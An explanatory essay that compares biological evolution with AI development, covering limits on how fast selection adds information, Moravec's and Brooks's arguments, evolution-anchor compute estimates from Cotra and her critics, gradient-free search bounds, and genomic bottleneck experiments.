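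The physicist Robert Worden extended the argument to species that reproduce sexually. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates his 1995 result that if each couple has N offspring on average, selection can add at most about log₂(N/2) bits of information per generation over the long run. With four offspring, the limit is one bit. He counts only information that shows up in the body or in behaviour. For example, if half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection leaves only blue, the species has gained one bit. All traits share the total, so the brain gets only part of it.

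Turing noticed a similar bottleneck in teaching. He pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted other channels, such as instructions in a language. Natural selection has no such channel, since an animal's death does not show which of its genes was at fault.

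### The dispute about sex

The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sexual reproduction greatly raises the limit. In his model, as Worden describes it, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good bits. Every generation, the population doubles and then the less fit half dies.

Suppose a genome has G = 10,000 bits. Random genomes have about 5,000 good bits, with a standard deviation of 50. Removing the worse half of the population raises the average by about 40. If the survivors only copy themselves, the differences among them soon run out, and further progress depends on new mutations, which add roughly one good bit per generation. If they mate, good bits from different parents come together in the same child. The children then vary nearly as much as the previous generation did, so removing the worse half again produces another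 large gain. The gain per generation is on the order of the square root of G, which would be about 10,000 bits for a genome with 100 million bits.

Worden objects that real fitness is closer to a product than a sum, so one zero makes the whole result zero. For example, a chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails, however good the others are, and nerve cells can't compute anything useful unless they connect to the right cells.

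This is a fair criticism of MacKay's model of how a new organ evolves. It is less convincing as a defence of Worden's limit, because many traits depend on a large number of genes with small effects. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general limit that can exceed the early ones by a factor as large as the population size. The limit can be higher because, in a finite population, a gene variant drifts at random until every individual has it or none does, and weak selection only has to bias which of these happens. Strong selection has to eliminate enough individuals to drive the entire change, so weak selection on many genes can add the same amount of information while eliminating far fewer individuals.

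To apply the limits to human evolution, we assume 6 million years since the split from the ancestors of chimpanzees and 25 years per generation, which gives 240,000 generations.

| Basis of the estimate | Bits per generation | Total since the split |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's usual rate | 0.29 | about 70,000 bits (9 kilobytes) |
| Worden's limit, four offspring per couple | 1 | 240,000 bits (30 kilobytes) |
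| Example from Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 144 million bits (18 megabytes) |

Starting from 7 million years ago would raise each total by a sixth. The table omits MacKay's model because it would hardly constrain human evolution. At 10,000 bits per generation, selection would have put all 100 million bits in their best state within about 10,000 generations, or 250,000 years.

The rate of 600 comes from an example with an effective population of 10,000 and a modest amount of selection. Hledík and colleagues use this example to show that selection could in theory specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and wasteful, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. The true total may well lie between the extremes, but they differ by a factor of about 2,000, so it remains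 very uncertain.

Worden concludes from his limit that the human brain contains very little new design information compared with what was already in the mammalian brain. *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, a critique of his work and MacKay's, reports that Worden had also concluded there was no time for an inborn device for acquiring language to evolve. It calls that claim highly dubious, with good reason. A limit on the number of bits does not limit their effects. A small genetic change that lets brain cells divide for longer, for example, might enlarge a whole region of the brain.

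Intelligence could be hard to find even if its design contains little information. A random password of 100 bits is short, but nobody will guess it. Evolution had an easier task than guessing a password because it could keep partial successes, though we don't know how many lucky combinations it needed. Still, the limits on selection show that a long history is compatible with a small amount of design. If selection adds only about a bit per generation, the hundreds of millions of years may reflect how slowly it adds information more than how much information intelligence requires. The number of animals that had to live and die in the process is a separate measure of what evolution needed.

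### Ten million times the original speed

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) tried to compare the speed of engineering directly with the speed of evolution. He compared the largest nervous systems of each period with the memory of the larger computers in common use, counting each neuron as one bit.

| Animals | Years ago | Neurons | Year for computers | Bits of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
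| Wormlike animals | 570 million | a few hundred | 1940 | a few hundred |
| First vertebrates | 470 million | 100,000 | 1955 | 100,000 |
| Amphibians | 370 million | a few million | 1965 | millions |
| Small mammals | 220 million | several hundred million | 1985 | 100 million |
| Apes | 30 million | 20 billion | 2000 | tens of billions |

Some of the biological dates have since changed, but the calculation does not depend on their exact values. Nervous systems took 540 million years to get from the first row to the last, and computers took 60 years, a ratio of 9 million. Moravec rounded this to a decade of computing for every hundred million years of evolution and wrote that we seem to be re-evolving mind "at ten million times the original speed".

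Moravec acknowledged that matching one bit to one neuron was arbitrary, and he was right that another fixed ratio would leave the speed unchanged. But it would change how far along the computers are. In 1998, he had put the brain's memory in its synapses, at about one byte each, or 100 trillion bytes. The 100 billion bits that he expected in ordinary computers by 2005 would match a human brain by his 2000 measure of one bit per neuron, but would fall short by a factor of 8,000 by his 1998 measure.

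A more serious problem is that the table tracks capacity, and a machine with a large memory may still have few abilities. Moravec's own paper put a well-equipped personal computer in 2000 level with an ape by memory, but put the robots of 2000 level with a guppy by processing speed. Their behaviour was closer to the guppy's, and perhaps not even at that level. The comparison shows that industry can expand hardware millions of times faster than evolution expanded brains, but it doesn't measure how fast machines were gaining abilities.

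Moravec did make predictions about abilities, and some of their dates have passed. In *Rise of the Robots*, written in 1999, he forecast that by 2010 there would be mobile robots as big as people, with minds roughly like a lizard's, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. He expected later generations of robots to learn like a mouse, then to rehearse actions mentally like a monkey, and by 2040 to reason like a human.

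The small robot vacuum cleaners he expected as a first step became a mass product in the 2000s, but the general-purpose household robot he predicted for 2010 did not arrive. His hardware forecast was more accurate. He thought matching a human brain would take 100 trillion instructions per second, and that cheap machines would provide this in the 2020s. Graphics cards costing less than $2,000 reached roughly that many arithmetic operations per second early in the decade.

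The order of events is a bigger problem for Moravec's account than the missed date. In his scheme, abstract reasoning belongs to the last generation of robots, which would build it on an earlier generation's ability to move about and simulate the physical world. Instead, computer programs became good at abstract reasoning while robots still struggled with housework. Moravec also said it would count against him if robots still lacked particular human or animal skills once they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. For now, housework looks like one such skill, although the hardware doesn't help until somebody has trained a network to use it.

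### Whether reasoning is the easy part

In *Intelligence without representation*, which he had written by 1987, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) argued that evolution's timetable shows which parts of intelligence are hard. He observed that evolution spent most of its time on the ability to move, sense the world and interact with it, and that problem solving, language and expert knowledge came late and quickly. He inferred that these later abilities must be fairly simple once a creature can already get about in its environment.

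If nervous systems are 600 million years old and our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago, 99 percent of that time had passed before the human line began. Writing has existed for less than a thousandth of one percent of it. Under Kimura's or Worden's limit, the human line also gained rather little new genetic information, which fits the idea that language and reasoning needed only a modest addition to an ape's brain.

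But Brooks assumes that time measures difficulty, which is the premise in question. The hard-steps model allows for one highly improbable step in the last 6 million years. Even if language was a simple addition to an ape's brain, it may not be simple for engineers who start without one.

His ranking has nevertheless predicted the progress of machines well. In 1959, Herbert Gelernter's program proved geometry theorems. In 1980, a robot called the Stanford Cart took five hours to cover 30 metres of an obstacle course, a performance Moravec compared to a slug's. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when robots still got lost in office corridors.

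Robots have improved a great deal since then, but the gap remains. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. That is impressive for a proof of concept, but it means one failure in 25, and Moravec wrote in 1999 that industrial customers wanted robots to work for at least six months between missteps. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. In the same month, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859.

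Perception fits the ranking less well than movement does. Brooks grouped sensing and moving together as the hard part, but neural networks became good at recognising objects in photographs in the 2010s, before they could hold a sensible conversation.

The order may also reflect the supply of training data rather than inherent difficulty. People have written down a great deal of reasoning, but hardly anyone records the forces in their fingers while folding a shirt. If such recordings were as common as text, robots might have progressed much faster.

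Moravec offered another explanation, that machines easily overtook us at arithmetic because we are much worse at it than at seeing and moving. Hundreds of millions of years of selection have made animals extremely good at seeing and moving, because those that did either badly tended to die, but hardly any selection favoured skills like long division. Moravec estimated that a person calculating uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit per second, and that the same neurons, rewired as arithmetic circuits, could outperform an early computer by a factor of a million.

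I think evolutionary time is most useful for judging how hard it is for AI to match humans at an ability. A long period of selection on an ability suggests that humans are close to the best their biology allows, so a machine has to be very good to match them. It is weaker evidence of how hard a modest version of the ability is to build. The history of reasoning programs fits this view, since humans have had little time to evolve a talent for formal proofs and are therefore easier for a machine to match.

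Brooks also argued that AI research should begin with mobile robots, which would use the world as its own model instead of detailed internal descriptions of it. This claim has held up less well than his ranking. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni's *Intelligence without Robots* argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and proposes using software environments such as operating systems and databases instead. Experiments there are cheaper and need less specialised skill. Many of today's AI agents work in such environments.

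Turing had already doubted that a learning machine needs legs or eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, as proof that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. The example is weaker than he made it sound, because Keller could walk and had a sense of touch. Language models are a better test. They learned to reason about mathematics and write programs without moving anything, and some can now control a humanoid body, so they acquired these skills in the opposite order from the one Brooks recommended.

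A defender of Brooks can reply that these models learned from text by people who had bodies and who wrote down much of what they learned by moving and seeing. That is true, and it may explain how the models could skip a stage that animals could not. A machine with access to human writing does not have to move to reason, but a search that began without it, as evolution did, might still have to produce movement first.

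## How much computation evolution used

How much searching evolution did depends on the number of animals as well as the number of years. A year of selection among 10²¹ worms involves far more trials than a year of selection among a few thousand apes. A count of computer operations can include both. One *FLOP* is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. If we know roughly how many FLOP a computer would need to imitate every nervous system that ever lived, we can compare evolution with the training of a neural network in the same unit.

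### From insects to operations

In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to rerun the evolution of nervous systems in one year. They began with insects, which make up much of the animal life on land. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. This assumption is generous, since most smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. They then multiplied by ten to allow for small crustaceans, birds, mammals and other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

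The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much of its detail matters, which nobody knows. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would also require a computer that runs a billion times faster than nature.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1–10 | 10³⁴–10³⁵ |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
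| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10⁹–10¹⁰ | 10⁴³–10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end should be 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × 1 FLOP/s per neuron = 10³⁴ FLOP/s. A lower end of 10³¹ would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of a FLOP/s.

The correction strengthens their conclusion that a century of improvement in computers would not be enough. The best supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and they assumed a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would give about 10³¹ FLOP/s, which is close to the printed lower end but only a thousandth of the corrected one.

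### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate when somebody could afford to train *transformative AI* (TAI), software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several biological quantities as guesses at the computation required. The largest, the *evolution anchor*, is all the computation done by animal nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans.

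She put the first neurons about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For the computation in each second, she counted nematodes, the group of tiny roundworms that includes *C. elegans*. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive at any time, and she took 10²¹. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so she allowed 10,000 FLOP/s per worm:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

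Seven billion human brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would add nearly as much computation per second as the worms, but humans were absent for almost all of those 600 million years.

Shulman and Bostrom's figures are speeds, so we multiply them by the 30 million seconds in a year to compare them with Cotra's total. Their corrected range becomes about 3 × 10⁴¹ to 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. The lower end is close to Cotra's estimate, although she counted different animals. If only the most detailed models of neurons are adequate, her figure is about ten *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten) too low.

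### The smaller anchors

The *lifetime anchor* is the computation one brain does while a person grows up and learns. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 32 years, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thought neural networks would need more because they learn much less efficiently than brains. GPT-3 had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, a network that plays the video game StarCraft, on ten thousand lifetimes of play. She raised the figure a thousandfold, to 10²⁷ FLOP. She then ruled out or discounted amounts that companies could already have afforded, since nobody had produced transformative AI with them, which moved her median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

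The *genome anchor* is based on the idea that evolution searched through genomes, which are much smaller than brains. The human genome contains about 750 million bytes, so Cotra imagined a network with that many weights. She assumed it would run at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and that each trial would last about five years, since selection depends on how an animal's whole life turns out. With one trial per weight, the total is 7.5 × 10⁸ trials × 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or about 10³³ FLOP. Her full formula gives 3 × 10³³. She doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact network, because it would have to do millions of times more operations per weight than existing ones.

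Three further estimates assume an ordinary neural network that does about ten times as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in how much experience the network needs, from seconds to years, before its performance can be measured.

The largest known training run, for the 2025 language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training computation has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The last column of the table below shows how long the remaining gap would take to close at that rate.

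| Anchor | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Weight she gave it | Multiple of Grok 4's run | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 20 | 2 |
| Neural network, seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 20,000 | 6 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 6 million | 10 |
| Neural network, hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 60 million | 11 |
| Neural network, months to years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 200 billion | 16 |
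| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 200 trillion | 20 |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 percent probability to even the evolution anchor being too low. All her figures assume 2020 methods, and better methods would reduce them. Companies may also have done training runs larger than Grok 4's without publishing their size, but a run ten times larger would shorten each wait by less than a year and a half.

### Could computers catch up with evolution?

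Training compute could not keep growing at its recent rate for twenty years, because the runs would become too expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs rises 3.5-fold a year. If such a run costs $100 million today, in about 11 years it would cost as much as the whole world now produces in a year, and it would still use only about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. After that, training compute could grow only as computing became cheaper. Chip performance per dollar has recently improved by about 49 percent a year, and at that rate closing the rest of the gap would take nearly 40 more years. If spending never increased, closing the gap from Grok 4 through cheaper chips alone would take about 83 years.

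Other limits would apply much sooner. The total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the computing power used in the largest training runs. Developers can outpace the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so even taking all of it would give them only three to five times as much. Developers have also been running training for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to this. If developers stop lengthening their training runs, growth could slow after 2027.

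The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second, so the site would need about two trillion years to do 10⁴¹ operations. If human-level AI requires as much computation as evolution used, it is therefore unlikely to arrive within a few decades.

### The missing environment

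A neuron is useful only if it responds to something, and evolving animals had a whole planet to respond to. Nuño Sempere, a critic of the evolution anchor, argued that it should include the computation needed to simulate the environment as well as the brains. Jennifer Lin, another critic, added that rerunning evolution would also require simulating bodies and generating different brain designs.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) collected these criticisms and tried to quantify them. The additions they attribute to Sempere range from 5 × 10²⁷ to at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, negligible compared with 10⁴¹. At the other extreme, simulating the Earth molecule by molecule would raise the total to 10⁶⁰. They spent about 15 hours trying to identify the simplest world in which intelligence might evolve, and made little progress.

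Suppose we use as much computation to simulate the environment as we use for the brains, 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each 10-by-10-metre plot would get 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about the power of a games console from 2013. That is enough to simulate a fairly detailed landscape. But if the same amount of computation has to simulate the surroundings of 10²¹ worms separately, each worm gets 10,000 FLOP/s, which is too little to simulate much soil.

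Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for producing intelligence would closely resemble nature. Engineers could design one to reward abstract reasoning, for example, and AI programs already learn in settings that take little computation to run, such as games and symbolic mathematics. This is a good argument about how much computation engineers would need, but it doesn't bear on how much evolution used. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that critics of the anchor often fail to distinguish the two.

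### An estimate from sunlight

Almost all life depends on energy from the Sun, so sunlight might limit how much computation evolution could have done. Ege Erdil converted this energy into operations at the theoretical minimum energy per operation and got 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought living things were far less efficient than that. They got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the energy efficiency of a human brain, and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using that of the whole body. They offered these figures as upper limits, and both are slightly below Cotra's estimate.

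These totals are hard to reconcile with their description of the method, which starts from all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The planet receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, using all that sunlight at the same efficiency for 10¹⁶ seconds gives nearly 10⁴⁷ FLOP, about a million times their result. Their figure makes sense only if roughly a millionth of the sunlight powered anything like a nervous system. That may be reasonable, but the result then depends on the fraction chosen, so the match with Cotra's figure is weak evidence that either is right.

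### A bound or a forecast

Yudkowsky rejects the whole comparison. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) includes an imagined conversation from 2006 with somebody who adds up the computation of all brains before modern humans, gets 10⁴³ operations, and concludes that human-level AI is a long way off. Yudkowsky answers that a brain also uses about 20 watts, yet nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive as soon as a computer can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of things at once, while a chip can do a billion steps a second, one after another. The computation needed to build AI also falls as people learn more about how to build it, and the rate of that fall can't be worked out from biology.

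This is a strong objection to treating 10⁴¹ FLOP as the amount that AI will need, but a weaker one to treating it as an upper bound. A computer could in principle use that many operations to simulate animals and select among them, whereas having 20 watts available doesn't suggest any method. Even so, the bound could be too low. Besides the computation needed to simulate the environment, Erdil suggests adding up to six more orders of magnitude in case evolution on Earth was unusually lucky, which is the selection effect again.

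Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends Cotra's method on these grounds. He thinks it is very unlikely that anyone will create transformative AI by blind trial and error on the scale she describes. He accepts that good training data and environments could be harder to get than computing power. But if even the most extravagant amounts of computation become affordable this century, he would be surprised if researchers found no way to use them. He gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance by 2036, 50 percent by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

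The figure for 2100 depends partly on Cotra's projection that somebody could afford the full amount of computation in the evolution anchor by then, which requires computing to keep getting cheaper for decades. Karnofsky's argument for the earlier dates depends less on falling prices, because the amounts of computation involved are much smaller.

### Why a designed search can need fewer trials

Engineers probably need far less computation than evolution used. Natural selection keeps producing the same lethal mutations, for example, and doesn't exploit the fact that similar mutations often have similar effects. Cotra adds that populations in nature are as large as their food supply allows, which may be much larger than an efficient search would need. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which.

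The advantage of gradient descent is easier to quantify. It gets a direction for every weight, while selection gets only one result per animal. Suppose a network has *d* weights, and its error is the squared distance between its current weights and the best ones. The slope then gives the exact direction of the best weights, and a single step of the right length reaches them, however large *d* is. If we can only measure the error, we can instead pick a random direction in each round, try steps of various lengths and keep the best. When *d* is large, a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to the correct one, and on average the best step along it removes only 1/*d* of the remaining error. Reducing the error to a hundredth of its original size therefore takes about 4.6 × *d* rounds, which is 460 for a hundred weights and 4.6 million for a million weights.

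Experiments in *Optimization of Convex Functions with Random Pursuit* (2011) show the same pattern. On a simple function, the gradient methods needed one step regardless of the number of dimensions, while the number of steps the random searches needed grew in proportion to it.

One could instead measure the slope for each weight separately by running the network once with the weight slightly higher and once with it slightly lower. For GPT-3's 175 billion weights, that would take 350 billion runs for a single step of gradient descent. Backpropagation computes all the slopes with about as much computation as a few runs.

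A cleverer way of choosing what to measure doesn't remove the problem. Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, proved that a search that can only measure the error needs a number of measurements proportional to at least

*d* × min(*d*, √(*LR*²/ε))

Here ε is the error we are willing to accept, *R* limits how far away the best point can be, and *L* limits how quickly the slope can change. A good gradient method needs about √(*LR*²/ε) steps. If that is 1,000 steps and there are a million weights, the blind search needs about a billion measurements, apart from constant factors. This holds even if the search can use randomness, learn from every earlier measurement and do unlimited calculation between measurements.

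Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, found that the penalty for noisy problems is a factor of at most √*d* in the rate of convergence. This typically means up to *d* times as many steps, because the error in such problems shrinks with the square root of the number of steps. *Randomized gradient-free methods in convex optimization* (2022) helps explain the penalty. An estimate of the slope from one random direction is correct on average, but its average squared length is *d* times that of the true slope, so most of it is noise.

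All these results are for convex functions, which are shaped like a bowl with no separate valleys to get stuck in. The error of a neural network has a more complicated shape, and a blind search may be at less of a disadvantage if only a few directions matter. *Gradientless Descent* (2019) describes a method for which the number of function evaluations grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in general, but only with its logarithm when few directions matter.

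We can't simply divide 10⁴¹ by the number of weights in a network to get the computation that AI needs. Evolution varied genes, and a genome is much smaller than the set of connections it helps to build. Gradient descent also applies only to the inner loop, where it finds good weights for a design such as the transformer. Researchers found the design itself through insight and trial and error, without a gradient to follow.

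Still, training has clearly produced some abilities much more efficiently than evolution did. Cotra notes that AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP, less than one second of evolution's computation. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons. Grok 4's training run corresponds to about 50 seconds of evolution by the same measure. Language models have the advantage of learning from text written by people, whom evolution had already made intelligent, but AlphaStar's many lifetimes of practice took very little computation by evolution's standards. These cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI needs a search on evolution's scale, unless the abilities still missing require vastly more computation than the ones networks already have.

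### How Cotra's forecast fared

Cotra combined her anchors with projections of spending, chip prices and improvements in methods. According to the blogger Scott Alexander, the result in *Biological Anchors* was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median estimate to 2040.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) is a post-mortem on the forecast. Alexander considers a median in the 2050s no longer plausible and attributes most of the error to one input, the growth of effective compute, which is the amount of computation combined with the efficiency of methods. Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Computation alone grew 3.6-fold a year, and better methods multiplied that by another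 3.0, where the forecasts had assumed about 1.3. Over six years, 3.6-fold annual growth compounds to a factor of about 2,200, and 10.7-fold growth to 1.5 million.

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on progress in methods than on any other main part of the model. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's version, its forecast for human-level AI moved to 2030.

The evolution anchor contributed little to the forecast's error. Alexander gives the anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's own figure. But he also finds that the forecast barely changes if it drops the highest and lowest anchors and uses only the one based on a brain-sized network that learns tasks lasting hours to days.

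Some critics think the post-mortem is too kind to Cotra. One argues in a published rejoinder that averaging several guesses helps only if at least some have a sound connection to how people will build AI, and that the computation done by nematodes has none. The critic also points to models that reason at length before answering, which improved results without a matching increase in training. Yudkowsky had warned that new methods would upset this kind of extrapolation. Alexander agrees that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050, but thinks reasoning models are too small a change to explain the error.

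Another reply is that Cotra's original median, near 2050, could still turn out to be reasonable because she was forecasting transformative AI. On her account, this would raise the growth of the world economy from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent, and a system could match people at most cognitive tasks years before the economy grew that fast. This is a fair point about her forecast, but her assumption about methods was too low whichever definition one uses.

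## What brains inherit and what neural networks must learn

A newborn animal has a brain already shaped by evolution, but a language model starts training with random weights. Training is therefore comparable to part of evolution as well as to learning within a lifetime, because it also has to produce abilities that many animals have from the start.

The neuroscientist Zador (2019) concludes in *A critique of pure learning* that training a network has to do what evolution and learning within a lifetime do together in animals. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning", the usual term for training on examples with known answers.

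Language models also have a faster kind of learning, called *in-context learning*. A trained model picks up a task from instructions or examples in its input, without changing its weights.

| Stage | Animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the learner | Evolution, over millions of years | Researchers' work, over years |
| Setting the connections | Growth and learning, over a lifetime | Training from random weights, over weeks or months |
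| Adapting to the task at hand | Short-term learning and memory | In-context learning, within one input |

### Born ready

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring rules in the genome and not from clever learning. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, a colt walks within hours, and a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months. None has time to learn these skills the way a neural network would. One network that answered questions about pictures needed more than ten million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second without sleeping would need about four months to collect that many answers.

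Deer mice provide good evidence that complicated behaviour can be innate. Closely related species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

Natural selection can favour such head starts. Suppose one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth, while a rival starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. If they are otherwise equal, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay if it leads to better performance in the end, or if conditions change too quickly for genes to keep up. For example, an animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

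Zador's argument is strong for spiders and mice but weaker for humans, who, as he says, spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. His 2019 claim that networks did not approach a four-year-old's language or reasoning is also out of date. Language models have since learned both with hardly any built-in knowledge of either, so a network with enough data can make up for a lack of innate wiring.

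### Fitting a brain into a genome

Whatever a brain inherits has to fit in the genome. The 750 million bytes in Cotra's genome anchor equal 6 billion bits, which corresponds to about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each.

Zador compares this with the size of a full wiring diagram. If a brain has 10¹¹ neurons, naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Naming the targets of 10¹⁴ connections takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes, not counting the strength of each connection. The genome is about 600,000 times too small to hold this diagram, even if every letter described the brain.

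The roundworm *C. elegans* does not have this problem. Its 302 neurons have about 91,000 possible connections between them, and its genome can hold some 200 million bits, which is enough to specify every connection. The wiring is in fact largely the same from one worm to the next.

A human genome can only contain rules for growing a brain, not a list of its connections. These rules can be very short. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size, and much of the mammalian cortex seems to consist of similar modules repeated many times. Zador calls this limit a *genomic bottleneck* and suspects that it helps, because it favours general rules over detailed ones that work in only a few situations.

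The calculation rules out an inherited list of connections, but it doesn't show that people inherit little. It assumes that any neuron can connect to any other, and a regular pattern of connections takes far fewer bits to describe than an arbitrary one. Experiments would have to show how much useful behaviour can fit into a short set of rules.

### The genomic bottleneck experiments

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two artificial networks. One performed a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The other was much smaller and represented the genome. Each neuron in the task network had a binary label. The genome network took the labels of two neurons as input and output the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produced all the task network's weights.

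The team, which included Zador, began by training the task network briefly from random weights. They then trained the genome network to approximate the resulting weights, put the approximations back into the task network, and trained that network again. For the image tasks, they repeated this cycle 500 times. They then measured the task network's performance with weights taken directly from the genome network, before any further training.

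| Task | Compression | Random weights | Weights from the genome network | Ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 10% | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 10% | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 10% | 76% | 89% |

The percentages are the share of new images the network classified correctly. In the smallest version, 613 numbers were enough to generate the 636,010 numbers in a digit-recognising network. When the team shuffled the weights produced by one genome network, accuracy fell to chance, so the rules had encoded which connections mattered.

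The method also worked for tasks with rewards. On the video game *BeamRider*, a network started out playing almost as well as a fully trained one, even at about 3,500-fold compression. At 4.9-fold compression, a simulated cheetah could run on its first attempt. Cheetahs that learned from random weights often learned odd ways to move, such as sliding on their backs, but those that started with compressed weights ran normally.

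Zador had expected innate structure to make learning faster, but the results were mixed. On the photographs, the compressed networks started at a higher level but improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that level by training. Rules from the digit task slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing, but rules from the photographs helped with a new task, reading house numbers. When the team transferred only the lowest layer, the network reached 50 percent accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when they copied the original weights directly. The cheetah also adapted faster to stronger gravity if its weights had been compressed.

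These experiments show that compact rules can produce useful innate abilities, at least in small networks. They provide little evidence about how hard such rules are to find. Both loops used gradient descent to search, and the team copied what each task network had learned back into its "genome", which animals cannot do. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic. Their compression is also well below the factor of 600,000 that a human brain would need if its wiring were arbitrary.

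### Is pretraining a kind of evolution?

In *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed the comparison with Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI. Karpathy pointed out that a zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built in that ability. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution, but developers can train a network to imitate text from the internet, which also gives it a great deal of ability before it starts learning from rewards. Karpathy called this step, known as pretraining, "crappy evolution", meaning the version practical with today's technology.

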